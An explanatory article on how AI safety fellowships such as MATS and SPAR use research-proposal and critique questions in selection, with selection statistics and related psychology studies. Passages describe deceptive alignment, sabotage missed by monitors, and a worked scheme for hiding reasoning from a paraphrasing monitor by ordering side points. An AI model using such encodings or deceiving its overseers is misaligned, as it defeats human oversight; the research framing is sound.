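# Application questions that ask AI safety candidates to propose research ideas or critique published work

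## What are these questions, and why do programs ask them?

AI safety is the research field that aims to prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence, such as systems deceiving their users or humans losing control of very capable systems. Many people enter it through fellowships and mentorship programs, where they spend a few months on a project under an established researcher. Places are scarce, and programs often ask applicants to do a small piece of research thinking on the application form.

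A proposal question asks for a research idea or a project plan. An invented example: "Describe an experiment you could finish in twelve weeks that would tell us whether a language model behaves differently when its instructions mention that nobody will read the output." (A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more of it, the technology behind ChatGPT.)

A critique question asks the candidate to assess a paper, a post or a research direction. The program may supply the subject or let the candidate choose it, as in this question: "Choose a published method for detecting lies told by language models. What is the weakest step in the argument that it works?"

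A prediction question asks candidates to predict the result of an experiment, which others may already know. For example, "Researchers train a model to refuse dangerous requests written in English. How often will it refuse the same requests in Swahili? Give a number and your reasons."

### Who asks, and what problem the answers solve

Both the programs and their individual mentors ask these questions. One applicant, who applied to seven programs including Astra, ERA, MARS, Pivotal, SPAR and MATS, explains in *Thoughts on interviewing candidates for AI safety* that at most of them, candidates apply first to the fellowship and then to particular mentors, who ask their own questions. At SPAR, a part-time remote program of three-month projects, the mentors decide what to ask.

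Most of the numerical evidence on these questions comes from MATS (now short for Machine Alignment, Transparency and Security), a 12-week fellowship that pairs fellows with mentors. Applicants choose which streams to apply to. MATS's *Frequently asked questions* defines a stream as one or more mentors with a shared research agenda.

The programs have far more applicants than places. MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022, its first round with open applications. In summer 2025 it accepted 4.3% of everyone who submitted the first form, or about 7% of those who completed all the stages. It now tells applicants to expect a rate of about 4–7%. SPAR is easier to get into but still selective. yeedrag (2025), in *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results*, put the acceptance rate for one SPAR round at around 18%. SPAR reported that in autumn 2025, 13% of people who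 applied to one or two projects got a place, compared with 33% of those who applied to six to ten.

With so many candidates, selectors would like to rely on track records, and MATS mentors do look for publications, blog posts and open-source projects. But many applicants have little of this. MATS accepts undergraduates and engineers changing careers as well as doctoral students, and said in its winter 2027 announcement that it wants talent that traditional pipelines might overlook. Applicants without a track record have to supply evidence of their ability in the application itself.

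*My MATS 11.0 application experience* is an account by one such person, who joined a stream run by OpenAI's safety team in autumn 2026. The author had research experience in mathematics and automated planning but none in machine learning. From the interview, the author got the impression that a written answer to the stream's question was the main reason for the invitation. Eight other streams rejected the author, so the case shows only that an essay can help get an outsider accepted, and gives little indication of how often this happens.

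Mentors also differ in how much they need a fellow's ideas. According to MATS's *Summer 2026* page, the mentors of a stream on defensive cybersecurity benchmarks will assign the direction, while the mentor of a stream on AI control (methods for using AI systems safely even if they are untrustworthy) proposes several projects but also welcomes pitches. A proposal question matters more to the AI control mentor than to the cybersecurity mentors, who mainly need someone able to carry out a plan.

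Applicants spend a lot of time on their answers. yeedrag spent 22 hours on a MATS application, including 13 on questions from streams, and received no offer. The successful autumn 2026 applicant spent 35 to 40 hours, including 20 to 25 on 14 questions for nine streams.

### How MATS chose its summer 2026 fellows

Each MATS stream reviewed its own applicants until cohort 10.0, for summer 2026, which was the first with a central review. In *My experience applying to MATS 6.0*, a candidate describes having nine interviews in one week, after which mentors sent MATS a ranking of the people they wanted.

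The fullest account of the newer process is *MATS fellow selection* (2026), an unsigned website in the form of an internal evaluation. Its page *How many applicants made it to each stage?* has these counts:

| Stage | Applicants | Share of all applicants | Share of previous stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% | |
| Passed the first screen | 1,991 | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Reached the streams | 804 | 36.5% | 40.4% |
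| Heard from at least one stream | 519 | 23.6% | 64.6% |
| Ranked by at least one stream | 189 | 8.6% | 36.4% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 5.7% | 66.7% |

MATS (2026) said in its announcement of the round that most people finished the first form in one to two hours. Applicants described their background, experience and motivation and picked one or more tracks, which are broad areas such as Empirical, Theory or Policy & Strategy. A language model then removed the 212 people who clearly fell below a minimum bar. It also rated each applicant against each stream on a four-step scale from strong advance to strong reject. The streams later saw these ratings (see *How well did the LLM's stream recommendations match actual rankings?*) but made their own decisions.

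The second stage cut the most people. A language model graded the application materials against rubrics, which are written lists of criteria and score levels, and a formula turned the grades into one number, the composite score. For the Empirical track, which 1,683 people chose, the formula was:

Composite = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

Technical execution was itself a weighted average of machine-learning engineering (50%), software engineering (30%) and mathematics (20%). MATS multiplied the research-skills grade by 1.0, 0.85 or 0.60 before using it in the formula, depending on whether the applicant's experience was direct, adjacent or distant relative to the streams in question.

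Suppose an applicant scores 3 for research skills, 3 for machine-learning engineering, 4 for software engineering, 2 for mathematics and 3 for soft skills, on a scale from 0 to 4. Technical execution comes to 3.1. The composite is 3.04 if the applicant's experience is directly relevant and 2.44 if it is distant, even though their ability is the same. According to *Are the composite weights right?*, MATS chose the weights by judgment rather than fitting them to data on earlier fellows. *Does the policy/governance rubric work?* describes the policy tracks' rubric, which replaced technical execution with analytical communication.

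In the third stage, applicants applied to specific streams, whose mentors could invite them to interviews or work tests and then drew up ranked lists. All 189 applicants ranked by at least one stream received either an offer or a place on the 63-person waiting list.

Exercises in research judgment came late in this sequence. *Do additional Stage-2 signals add value over the composite?* lists a coding-test score, a measure of engagement with AI safety, and a comparison of how each applicant prioritized AI risks as second-stage signals separate from the composite. The research-taste test came in the third stage, and each stream decided whether to use it. Research taste is the field's name for judgment about which questions and experiments are worth pursuing. Applicants evaluated a hypothetical research direction, which makes the test a critique question. *Does the research-taste work test predict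 rankings?* counts 791 Empirical applicants at that stage, of whom 393 took the test. *Work test score distributions & sub-score relationships* counts about 82 takers for a policy writing test.

This order limits what anyone can learn from the test scores. The 1,187 people MATS cut after the second stage never took the research-taste test, so no one knows whether some of them would have done well on it. Those who did take it already had good composite scores and had applied to streams that asked for the test.

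### What changed for later cohorts

For its autumn 2026 cohort (11.0), MATS moved standardized assessments into the second stage for certain tracks. One successful applicant took a research-taste test and a coding test, each about an hour and a half long, and had roughly a week to finish both along with the answers for streams. In the taste test, the applicant had to give hypotheses about a fictional scenario and choose among possible follow-ups, which combined critique with something closer to proposing research.

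The winter 2027 round requires more of applicants. MATS estimates on its application page that the first form now takes "a few hours". It includes two answers of about 200–600 words, a 20-minute reasoning test and, for some tracks, one to three further questions. Empirical applicants who pass it take one or two central assessments of research taste and technical implementation. Only those who advance again may choose streams. The streams then ask their own questions, which usually need short answers, though some ask for a longer research proposal. Mentors rank the applicants, applicants rank the streams, and a matching process gives each successful applicant one offer. MATS closed the first stage on 6 September 2026 and plans to send offers in early to mid-November.

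Within a year, a test that streams could ignore has become part of a central screening stage that many Empirical applicants must pass before any mentor reads their answers. This change fits an earlier suggestion on the selection website to make the test compulsory, or to choose more deliberately who takes it, so that its scores would be easier to interpret.

### The standing of the MATS selection analysis

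Almost every figure on how MATS applicants' scores relate to their results comes from the website. It names no author and is dated 10 May 2026. Its notes contain phrases such as "Saved to project memory", and *Does the composite score predict stream rankings?* cites a file called CLAUDE.md, where users of Anthropic's coding assistant keep instructions for it. Someone apparently produced much of the analysis with a language model's help.

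MATS's application pages and announcements do not mention the site, but they are consistent with it. MATS gave the size of the summer 2026 cohort as 120 fellows and 100 mentors, as the site does, and the 5.7% offer rate falls within the range MATS publishes. The autumn applicant's description of the research-taste test also resembles the site's. These matches make fabrication unlikely, but they don't confirm the statistics, which nobody can recompute without the applicants' records.

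The site's tables are more reliable than its prose, since they come from counts and the prose seems to have been loosely checked at best. The prose puts the number of people who advanced to the streams at about 600, but the table lists 804. Other routes explain part of the gap. *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* lists at least 146 people who entered without clearing the composite bar. The prose also puts the share of those who reached the streams and ended up ranked at about 30%, but the counts give 23.5%. According to the text, applicants in the lowest three fifths by composite "essentially never" reached the streams, but between 16% and 31% of each fifth did. On *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*, the share of applicants with a bachelor's degree grows according to the commentary but falls from 44% to 35% in the table.

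Definitions also differ between pages. One table lists 638 Empirical applicants at the third stage and another lists 791, because the first counts people by the furthest stage on record and the second counts anyone who had applied to any stream.

### Reading the two statistics

Evidence about selection often uses two measures. The first is AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a randomly chosen selected applicant scored higher than a randomly chosen unselected one. Suppose a program takes two people, with scores of 9 and 6, and turns down three, with scores of 7, 5 and 4. The selected person has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs, all except 6 against 7, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. The AUC would be 0.5 if scores were unrelated to selection, and 1.0 if every selected applicant scored higher than every unselected one.

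The AUC depends heavily on which applicants are included. Across all Empirical applicants, the composite predicted who would be ranked with an AUC of 0.82. Much of that was automatic, because MATS used the composite to decide which applicants the streams could see, and streams could not rank applicants they did not see. Among applicants who reached the streams, the AUC was 0.68 (95% confidence interval 0.63 to 0.72), a real but modest advantage over chance.

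The second measure, rank correlation (also called Spearman's rho), compares two orderings of the same people. It is 1 if the orders are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and near 0 if they are unrelated. If a test places four applicants in the order A, B, C, D and a mentor places them B, A, C, D, the rank correlation is 0.8. Among the 791 Empirical applicants at the third stage, the correlation between the composite score and the number of streams that ranked a person was 0.25, so higher scorers tended to be ranked by more streams, with many exceptions.

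## What have programs asked candidates to write?

In its early rounds, MATS, then called SERI MATS, left the application questions to its mentors. For the summer 2022 cohort, the organizers asked each mentor for questions "sufficient to select candidates they would be happy to mentor". Applicants could apply to several mentors but had to answer each one's questions. The program posted the questions on its website, so people could read them before deciding whether to apply.

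Successful applicants that year first did four weeks of part-time reading, then a two-week research sprint with a mentor. They went on to the eight-week program only if the sprint went well.

The winter 2022 cohort had 17 mentors and an application deadline of 24 October. The organizers warned that some mentors' questions were hard, and suggested that one strong application might be better than moderate applications to several streams. People could also apply with their own research proposal, independent of any mentor's agenda, but the organizers expected to be more selective with these applicants.

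### Hebbar's alignment problems

Vivek Hebbar, a winter 2022 mentor, wrote four problems as the application to work with him and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. The problems concern alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the goals that people intend. Hebbar expected them to be difficult and thought good answers would be valuable research. MIRI planned to give prizes, probably of about $5,000, for excellent answers.

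Applicants had to attempt at least one of two problems. One was a long critique that ended with a proposal. Candidates chose a published idea for aligning AI, such as training two systems to debate each other in front of a human judge, and a specific task for the AI. Hebbar's example was guarding a diamond in a room against robbers and drones, using cameras, motion sensors and weapons. Candidates described the training process in as much detail as they could, then picked two or three arguments from MIRI founder Eliezer Yudkowsky's list of reasons to expect advanced AI to end in disaster.

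For each argument, applicants had to explain in about 250 words what it meant for their chosen idea, whether it was valid, exactly what would go wrong in training and where the argument had loopholes. They then picked one argument and spent about 200 words on a change to the idea, or a new research direction, that would get around it. They also had to say whether they thought the change would work. They could add another 200 words on the idea's overall prospects. An answer that followed these guidelines would be 700 to 950 words long, not counting the description of training or the optional part. Hebbar told applicants not to bother shortening their answers if they had a lot of ideas.

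The other problem was to "solve alignment" under two simplifying assumptions: the candidate has a computer with unlimited speed and memory, and the AI's goal is to maximize the amount of diamond in the universe, which is much easier to define than human values. Hebbar set no word count for this one.

The remaining two problems were optional. One was to read a research post or report of 10 to 100 pages and summarize its main idea in at most 100 words. Candidates then had up to 100 more words to state what would have to be true of the world for the idea to work, before summarizing the key points. Hebbar included this problem mainly to find people who are good at explaining technical work. The other was to analyze one point from Yudkowsky's list, or from the replies by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano and DeepMind's alignment team.

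### Hubinger's questions about one paper

Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, based his application questions on a single paper. His MATS stream studied deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training to avoid being changed, while having different aims. According to MATS's *Deceptive Alignment*, a page online in May 2024, applicants had to write two answers of 250 to 1,000 words each.

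For one answer they summarized the arguments they considered most important in "Risks from Learned Optimization", a paper Hubinger co-wrote, "without using any terminology specific to that paper". For the other they chose one of three essay topics:

- which of the paper's arguments is most likely to be wrong, and why
- whether most of the existential risk from AI comes from outer alignment problems, inner alignment problems or neither
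- one way to structure an AI training process to reduce inner alignment problems

A system could fail at outer alignment, meaning the goal used in training isn't the one people want, or at inner alignment, meaning the trained system doesn't adopt that goal.

The essay topics included a critique question and something close to a proposal question, and applicants chose between them. A candidate who was good at finding flaws didn't have to come up with an idea. This let Hubinger see which kind of work each applicant preferred, but he had to compare answers to different questions. He added a difficult challenge question on deceptive alignment, and MATS told applicants to attempt it only if they enjoyed that kind of thing.

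### Two SPAR projects in 2026

SPAR mentors write questions for individual projects, so the questions can be much narrower. Its spring 2026 round offered more than 130 projects, according to *SPAR Spring 2026*. In *LessWrong interpretability research*, the blogger hobs copied out six questions for two projects from LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers post, and planned to answer them all. SPAR lists both projects in its spring 2026 round. Robert Krzyzanowski of Poseidon Research ran Encoded Reasoning, and Yuxiao Li, an independent researcher, ran the project on sparse geometry and formal verification.

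Krzyzanowski's project is about the reasoning that language models write out before they answer. Researchers want to read this text to check what a model is doing, but the model could use encoded reasoning, where its choice of words or punctuation hides information that helps it reach the answer and means nothing to a human reader. One defense is to have another model paraphrase the reasoning sentence by sentence, which should remove anything hidden in the wording.

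Applicants had to write a prompt that would encourage a model to encode its reasoning, describe a successful output and explain why it counted as a success. They then had to design an encoding scheme that would survive paraphrasing, and write a Python function to test whether a text keeps its meaning after paraphrasing. Finally, they had to write a prompt for a language model that monitors other models for encoded reasoning, and say whether the monitor would need other software or steps around the prompt.

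Li's questions were shorter and more conventional. Applicants had 250 words to describe a machine-learning or theoretical project they had worked on, including what went well and what was difficult. They had another 200 words to explain how they would use a sparse autoencoder, which breaks down a model's internal activity into many features, to detect features that store knowledge without affecting the model's output. They could also add a link to code or writing.

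Two projects in the same round collected quite different evidence. Li asked about past work and one technical idea, in 450 words altogether. Krzyzanowski did not ask about past work, and his applicants produced prompts and code that he could run. He let them use language models to write the Python function if they handled harder cases in which it is unclear whether the meaning has changed. MATS told summer 2026 applicants not to use language models to write any part of an application unless a particular form or test allowed it.

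### From mentors' questions to central ones

MATS kept the 2022 arrangement for several years. The announcement *SERI MATS* (2023) told that summer's applicants to read the streams' questions on the website and prepare answers before applying. For summer 2025, candidates filled in a general form before applying to particular mentors. According to *Apply to MATS 8.0*, the main criteria were still the answers to the mentors' questions and relevant research experience. It also repeated the warning that the questions could be quite hard.

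For summer 2026, MATS put questions of its own ahead of the mentors' questions. The selection website's page MATS's *Did AI-detected text in applications hurt outcomes?* lists two fields, "option A" and "option B", for each of three tracks, and counts the answers that were long enough for software to analyze:

| Track | Option A | Option B | Share of answers to option B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical | 516 | 1,072 | 68% |
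| Policy & Strategy | 116 | 291 | 71% |
| Technical Governance | 111 | 236 | 68% |

The Empirical track received 1,588 answers, equal to 94% of the number of people who chose it (1,683), so applicants probably picked one option each. About 70% chose option B in every track. The page gives the options' labels but not their wording, so it is unclear whether either one asked for a proposal or a critique, or why B was so much more popular. The field with the most answers, 1,977, held applicants' reasons for their top three choices, apparently from the question that asked them to rank AI risks.

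MATS also used a central research-taste test, which it calls the "nanobot scenario". MATS scored the test's two parts separately and placed each person at one of four levels, from below expectations to exceeding them. Everyone who took it worked on the same invented scenario, whichever streams they had applied to.

The reasoning test at the start of the winter 2027 round has fixed answers. MATS says it covers numerical literacy, probabilistic reasoning and spatial reasoning, and requires no preparation. The coding assessment for Empirical applicants who advance takes three to five hours, at least twice as long as the autumn 2026 coding test.

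This order saves applicants time. In 2022, someone who wanted to work with Hebbar had to attempt at least one of his hard problems before anyone had looked at their application. In summer 2026, only those who had passed the central stages had to answer mentors' questions. But a central question has to suit everyone in a track, so it cannot cover one mentor's subject in as much depth as Krzyzanowski's or Hubinger's questions do. Most applicants also never get to impress a particular mentor with an answer on that mentor's subject, which could matter for someone with an unusual background.

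Mentors still write questions, and some also set longer tasks. Neel Nanda's application includes about 12 hours of research, according to MATS, and a stream shared by mentors from Anthropic, OpenAI and other organizations has used a take-home test.

### What the questions fix and what they leave open

Some of these questions give candidates a topic and a text to read, while others give only a word limit. The questions also differ in whether a grader could show that an answer is wrong.

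| Question | Topic | Text to work from | Length or time | How a grader can check it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS reasoning test, winter 2027 | Fixed | None | 20 minutes | Right answers exist |
| Hubinger's summary | Fixed | One paper | 250–1,000 words | Compare it with the paper |
| Krzyzanowski's paraphrasing question | Fixed | A definition and a defense from one paper | No limit | Run the scheme on a model |
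| MATS research-taste test, autumn 2026 | Fixed | A fictional scenario | About 90 minutes | Judge the reasoning |
| Hebbar's diamond problem | Fixed | None | No limit | Look for gaps; no solution is known |
| Hebbar's critique of an alignment idea | Candidate's choice | Yudkowsky's list and a chosen idea | About 250 words per argument | Judge the reasoning |
| A stream's question about a research direction | Candidate's choice | Usually none | About 320 words | Judge the reasoning |

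**Summarizing a set text.** The ban on the paper's terminology makes Hubinger's summary task harder than it looks. The paper introduces terms such as "mesa-optimizer" (a trained system that itself searches for ways to achieve a goal). A candidate has to put the idea in ordinary words, perhaps like this: "Training selects programs that get good results, and a program can get good results by having a goal and planning how to reach it. Its goal may not be the one we intended, because several goals can lead to the same behavior during training. If the program knows it is being trained, it may even have a reason to behave well until training is over."

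Someone who had only learned the vocabulary would struggle to write this summary. But two good summaries could still differ, since Hubinger let candidates decide which arguments were most important.

A reasonable answer to Krzyzanowski's question about paraphrasing would be to build an example that can be tested. Suppose a model has to track whether an intermediate result is odd or even while it writes out its reasoning. It could write "therefore" for odd and "so" for even, but a paraphraser that rewrites each sentence would probably replace those words. The model could instead discuss two side points in one order for odd and in the reverse order for even. This hidden information would survive because paraphrasing one sentence at a time wouldn't change the order.

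The candidate could also shuffle the side points and check whether the model then makes more mistakes, which would be evidence that it was using their order. If accuracy stayed the same, the order was probably only decoration, and the output would not count as encoded reasoning under the question's definition. A mentor could run the same test, which makes this answer easier to check than an essay.

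**Attempting a problem nobody has solved.** For the diamond problem, Hebbar wanted detailed pseudocode, because descriptions in words can hide the difficult steps. A candidate might begin by having the computer consider every possible plan, predict how much diamond each would produce and carry out the best one. Unlimited computing power makes this search possible, but the computer also needs an accurate model of the universe. It could get one by trying every possible program and keeping those that reproduce everything its sensors have recorded.

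The next step, comparing plans, is harder because the computer has to count the diamond in each predicted future, and a program found this way doesn't label which of its variables stand for carbon atoms. The candidate could avoid this by having the computer count what a diamond detector reports, but then the best plan might be to tamper with the detector.

A candidate who got stuck here could still submit a strong answer. Hebbar told people not to worry about polish, to submit every difficulty they noticed, and to explain why their failed ideas did not work. He also asked, "Suppose you run it and it fails; how did it fail?" A few days before the deadline, he added that anyone using deep learning had to specify the model's architecture and the loss function (the quantity that training minimizes), and explain why they expected the system to generalize as claimed. This made it harder for candidates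 to just say that training would somehow produce the right goal.

According to one applicant's account, *My MATS 11.0 application experience*, the most common question in the autumn 2026 streams asked applicants to discuss a research direction that interested them. Candidates have to find a question worth asking and describe an experiment that would help answer it. The applicant's answers averaged about 320 words. The applicant's successful answer for the OpenAI stream named the models to use and the evaluations to run, and explained how intermediate results would affect the next steps.

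MATS told applicants that strong answers usually took 45 to 90 minutes. This applicant needed about two hours for each, and spent much of that time thinking of ideas rather than writing. A newcomer has to learn enough about an area to know what others have tried, while someone who works in it may have several ideas ready. Krzyzanowski's applicants had less of this to do, because the question explained the phenomenon and the defense they had to beat.

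None of these questions is a prediction question, though Hebbar and Krzyzanowski asked candidates to predict how their own ideas would turn out. Krzyzanowski could check whether a prompt produced the output the candidate described, but Hebbar could not test the diamond schemes, which assumed an infinite computer. The autumn 2026 research-taste test comes closest because it asked for hypotheses, but its scenario was fictional, so graders had no real result to compare them with.

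## What can a proposed research idea show about its author?

A full research proposal has six parts: a problem, a reason it matters, a hypothesis, an experiment, a result that would count against the hypothesis, and a plan for the first week. It is useful to read each part separately because candidates can be good at some and bad at others, and can get help with some more easily than others.

### Reading a 150-word proposal

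Here is an invented answer to a question that asks for a project a fellow could finish in twelve weeks. A transcript is the step-by-step record of what an AI system did on a task.

> Companies use one language model to check another's coding work for sabotage. Published tests of these monitors mostly use short transcripts, but coding agents now work for hours. If monitors miss more sabotage in long transcripts, the detection rates companies rely on are too high. I expect detection to fall with length because the suspicious step is a smaller part of the text. I would take 100 transcripts that each contain a known act of sabotage and pad them with harmless steps from other tasks to 4 and 16 times their length. I would pad 100 clean transcripts in the same way to measure false alarms. If detection at a fixed false-alarm rate falls by less than five percentage points, I would abandon the hypothesis.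 In the first week I would build 20 padded transcripts, run one monitor on them and read every case it missed to see why.

The candidate starts with a difference between how researchers test monitors and how companies use them. Finding such a gap takes some knowledge of the tests and some thought about what they are for. A weaker answer might begin, "AI agents are becoming more capable and we need better ways to oversee them", which shows only that the candidate has heard of the topic. But a candidate can easily borrow a good problem, because papers often end with a list of questions for future work. A grader can at least check whether researchers have used mostly short transcripts. If they haven't, the candidate has probably read too little, which matters less in a newcomer than in a doctoral student who works on monitors.

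The candidate also says who would care about the result: companies that trust the published detection rates. People in AI safety call this kind of account a theory of change. MATS wants fellows in its Empirical track to be able to explain how their work would reduce risk and whether it could be published. "This could help prevent a catastrophe" is a weak theory of change because it fits almost any project. Even a strong one may show only that the candidate has taken an introductory course, where arguments about monitoring are common.

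The candidate's hypothesis is that detection falls because the suspicious step becomes a smaller part of the text. Including a cause makes this more useful than a prediction that detection will fall, because it has other testable consequences. "Transcript length may affect monitors" would be much weaker, because any result would fit it. If the candidate is right, monitors should do better when the sabotage takes up more steps, and its position in the transcript shouldn't matter. If monitors instead lose track of early steps, they should still catch sabotage near the end. The candidate mentions none of this. A supervisor could have suggested the hypothesis in one sentence, so working out what follows from it would be better evidence of the candidate's own thinking.

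Adding clean transcripts is the best decision in the proposal. A monitor that flagged everything would catch all the sabotage, so a detection rate means little without a false-alarm rate. The padding is less well thought out, because steps from other tasks may look out of place and the monitor may react to that instead of the length. The experiment could also be cheaper. If detection holds up at 16 times the original length, the candidate probably doesn't need the 4-times version. A weak proposal might involve training six new monitors on 50,000 transcripts, which would cost far more without showing that the candidate knows which comparison matters. An experienced colleague can greatly improve a candidate's choice of comparisons just by asking, "What about false alarms?"

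The candidate gives a threshold for what would count against the hypothesis, but it doesn't suit the experiment. If a monitor catches 70 of the 100 acts of sabotage, the standard error of that rate is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 100), or about 4.6 percentage points, so a measured drop of five points could easily be due to chance. Using the same 100 transcripts at every length reduces the noise, but the candidate should have worked out by how much. Choosing a sensible threshold is a better sign than including one, which anyone can learn to do from a guide. A candidate who writes that "a negative result would also be interesting" hasn't said what a negative result would be.

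Reading the missed cases is a good plan for the first week because it might show that the padding broke the transcripts or that the monitor's instructions were unclear. The candidate also needs to run the monitor on the original transcripts, or nobody can tell whether it missed the sabotage because of the added length. A plan to "review the literature and set up the code" is weak, though a newcomer may need to do that. People usually learn to make good first-week plans by running experiments, perhaps in an unrelated field, and that experience is useful to a mentor even if the idea came from someone else.

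A grader can't tell from these 150 words whether the candidate thought of the project. Any of the strong parts could have come from the candidate's reading, a supervisor or a language model. The mistakes are harder to explain this way, because a careful supervisor would probably have noticed the mistake in the threshold. Good controls combined with careless arithmetic look like the work of a capable person without help, but if a program rewarded mistakes for this reason, candidates would soon submit more of them.

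### Tests of scientific thinking

Reading proposals this way depends on the reader's judgment. Psychologists have tried to measure some of the same abilities with standard questions, and in one case they followed up the people who answered.

Frederiksen and Ward's *Measures for the Study of Creativity in Scientific Problem-Solving* (1978) described four tests they had developed at the Educational Testing Service, which runs the Graduate Record Examination (GRE), a standardized test for graduate school applicants. Frederiksen and Ward wanted tasks that resembled a scientist's work but were simple enough to score consistently.

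| Test | What students received | What they wrote | Nearest part of an AI safety application |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formulating Hypotheses | A study and its main finding | Possible explanations | The hypothesis in a proposal |
| Evaluating Proposals | Short research proposals, supposedly by undergraduates | Criticisms | A critique question |
| Solving Methodological Problems | A difficulty in planning a study | Possible solutions | The experiment in a proposal |
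| Measuring Constructs | The definition of a trait such as leadership | Ways to observe it without ratings or self-reports | The choice of what to measure |

A sample item for the hypothesis test gave the average IQ of 822 children, grouped by birth weight. The average rose from 84.8 in the lightest group to 95.9 in the heaviest. Students had to suggest explanations and mark the one they thought best. A student might write that poverty leads to both low birth weight and lower test scores.

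The tests were part of a GRE psychology exam in October 1973, and 3,586 candidates provided complete data. Each had 25 minutes for two or three items. Scorers sorted the answers into categories that four judges had ranked by quality, and a computer then calculated six scores for each item. Three scores measured quality, one counted all ideas, one counted unusual ideas, and one counted ideas that were both unusual and good. An idea generally counted as unusual if it made up no more than 5% of all answers. Two scorers working separately agreed well, with a median reliability of 0.90 for the number of ideas and 0.80 to 0.83 for quality, where 1 is perfect. AI safety programs would find this scoring method hard to copy, since candidates who choose their own topics don't give answers that fit one list of categories.

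The new scores overlapped only partly with the GRE. After correcting for measurement error, Frederiksen and Ward found a median correlation of 0.44 between GRE verbal scores and the quality of ideas, and 0.20 between verbal scores and the three counts. Students who had many ideas didn't generally have better ones.

Students were also only moderately good at recognizing their best ideas. On the hypothesis test, where quality scores could reach 25.4, answers averaged 17.9 overall. The answers students marked as their best averaged 19.7, while each student's highest-rated answer averaged 22.1. Applicants answering a proposal question also have to choose among their ideas, so a mediocre proposal may come from someone who had a better idea and discarded it.

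Frederiksen and Ward sent the candidates questionnaires about their work in April 1975, when most of those who had gone on to graduate school were finishing their first year. The main analysis covered 251 students, about 60 for each test. For the quality scores, 21 of 462 correlations with the questionnaire answers were statistically significant, compared with 23 expected by chance. For the counts, 37 of 504 were significant, compared with about 25 expected by chance.

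When the researchers averaged the results over the four tests, students with more ideas were more likely to report publications and collaborative research, but the correlations were weak (about 0.13 to 0.19). GRE scores were better than the number of ideas at predicting the quality of a student's department, but worse at predicting research activity.

This is the closest evidence here linking such answers to later research, but it has serious limits. Students returned only about half the questionnaires that reached them, they reported their own achievements, and one year is a short time in which to publish. Having many ideas in 25 minutes may also reflect energy or fast writing. Still, the result suggests a weakness in the usual proposal question, which collects one polished idea and doesn't show how many the candidate had. In 2022, Vivek Hebbar asked applicants to submit every difficulty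 they noticed, which is closer to what the counts measured.

### The Sternbergs' tests for graduate admission

Robert and Karin Sternberg, psychologists at Cornell University, designed similar tasks as a supplement to the GRE. In *Measuring Scientific Reasoning for Graduate Admissions in Psychology and Related Disciplines* (2017), they tested 124 Cornell undergraduates in one study and 149 in another. Students suggested reasons why a child cries when her nanny collects her from nursery school, designed an experiment on whether coffee improves exam results, and judged whether studies supported their conclusions, including one in which 200 students improved after a mathematics program but there was no comparison group. Students in the larger study also reviewed short research reports and assessed another reviewer's comments.

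For the hypothesis task, scorers counted valid explanations, and two scorers' totals correlated at 0.96 and 0.97 in the two studies. Scoring the experiments took more judgment, and the correlations were 0.78 and 0.81.

Task scores correlated weakly with general ability tests, and the correlations changed between studies. In the smaller study, the hypothesis and conclusion scores each correlated at −0.24 with scores on the mathematics section of the SAT, a college admission test. In the larger study, no correlation with SAT mathematics was significant, and all five tasks had small positive correlations with a letter-pattern puzzle. The students attended a selective university and had similar, high SAT scores, which tends to make such correlations smaller than in a broader group.

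Students who read more journal articles each month did better on every task except designing experiments, with correlations from 0.17 to 0.23. The number of laboratory courses they had taken made no significant difference. Reading papers may teach people to notice alternative explanations, or people who are good at noticing them may enjoy reading papers. Either way, someone comparing two proposals is partly comparing how much their authors have read, even when the topic requires little specialist knowledge.

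Sternberg, Wong and Sternberg (2019), in *The Relation of Tests of Scientific Reasoning to Each Other*, extended the tasks to sciences such as nutrition and agriculture. Among 88 students, the tasks again formed a group separate from the ability tests. In another study they used multiple-choice versions, and the scores were more closely related to scores on SAT reading and a number-series test. This is a reason to keep answers open-ended if a program doesn't want another ability test.

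Later studies used tasks closer to a proposal question. In *The Relation of Scientific Creativity and Evaluation of Scientific Impact*, Sternberg, Todhunter and colleagues (2020) asked 219 students across three studies to design research on a topic of their choice. Some students found the free choice very difficult, and the researchers had trouble comparing the answers. So in *Scientific Impact and Its Role in Scientific Reasoning*, Sternberg, Moravek and colleagues (2025) gave 75 undergraduates three subject areas and asked them to design studies that would have a high impact. In both papers, people who did well at designing studies tended to do well on the reasoning tasks. Skill at recognizing which published studies had been influential was less closely related to these skills and more closely related to scores on the ability tests.

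The Sternbergs acknowledged in 2017 that they had no data on whether their tests predicted success in graduate school or research. Their work supports the claim that open-ended research questions measure something the SAT and grades largely miss, but it doesn't establish that this quality makes people better researchers.

### Do promising ideas turn out well?

If experts can recognize good ideas in advance, a program could choose the candidates whose ideas look best. To test whether they can, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, paid people to carry out ideas that reviewers had already scored. The ideas were about prompting language models, in areas such as factual accuracy, bias and safety. Human researchers wrote 19 of them, and a system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model several generations old by 2026, wrote the other 24.

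Forty-three researchers each received a randomly chosen idea from topics they had picked. They could change details such as the dataset but not the central method. They spent an average of 103 hours on the work, and each then wrote a four-page paper. Fifty-eight reviewers, who didn't know where the ideas came from, wrote 181 reviews of the finished projects.

The table below gives average scores out of 10 before and after the work. The correlation shows whether the ideas that scored higher beforehand also scored higher afterwards.

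| | Human ideas: before | After | Correlation | AI ideas: before | After | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | −0.08 | 5.78 | 4.73 | −0.02 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 0.21 | 5.65 | 3.90 | −0.32 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 0.02 | 6.00 | 4.13 | 0.17 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 0.16 | 5.38 | 3.41 | −0.09 |

The AI ideas looked better at first but lost their lead once people had tried them. Human ideas then had higher average scores, but the differences weren't statistically significant when Si and colleagues counted each idea once.

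For anyone grading applicants, the correlations matter more than the averages. Reviewers gave the human ideas almost the same average effectiveness score before and after, but the correlation between the two sets of scores was only 0.02. They were about right on how well the group would do overall, but had almost no success predicting which ideas would work.

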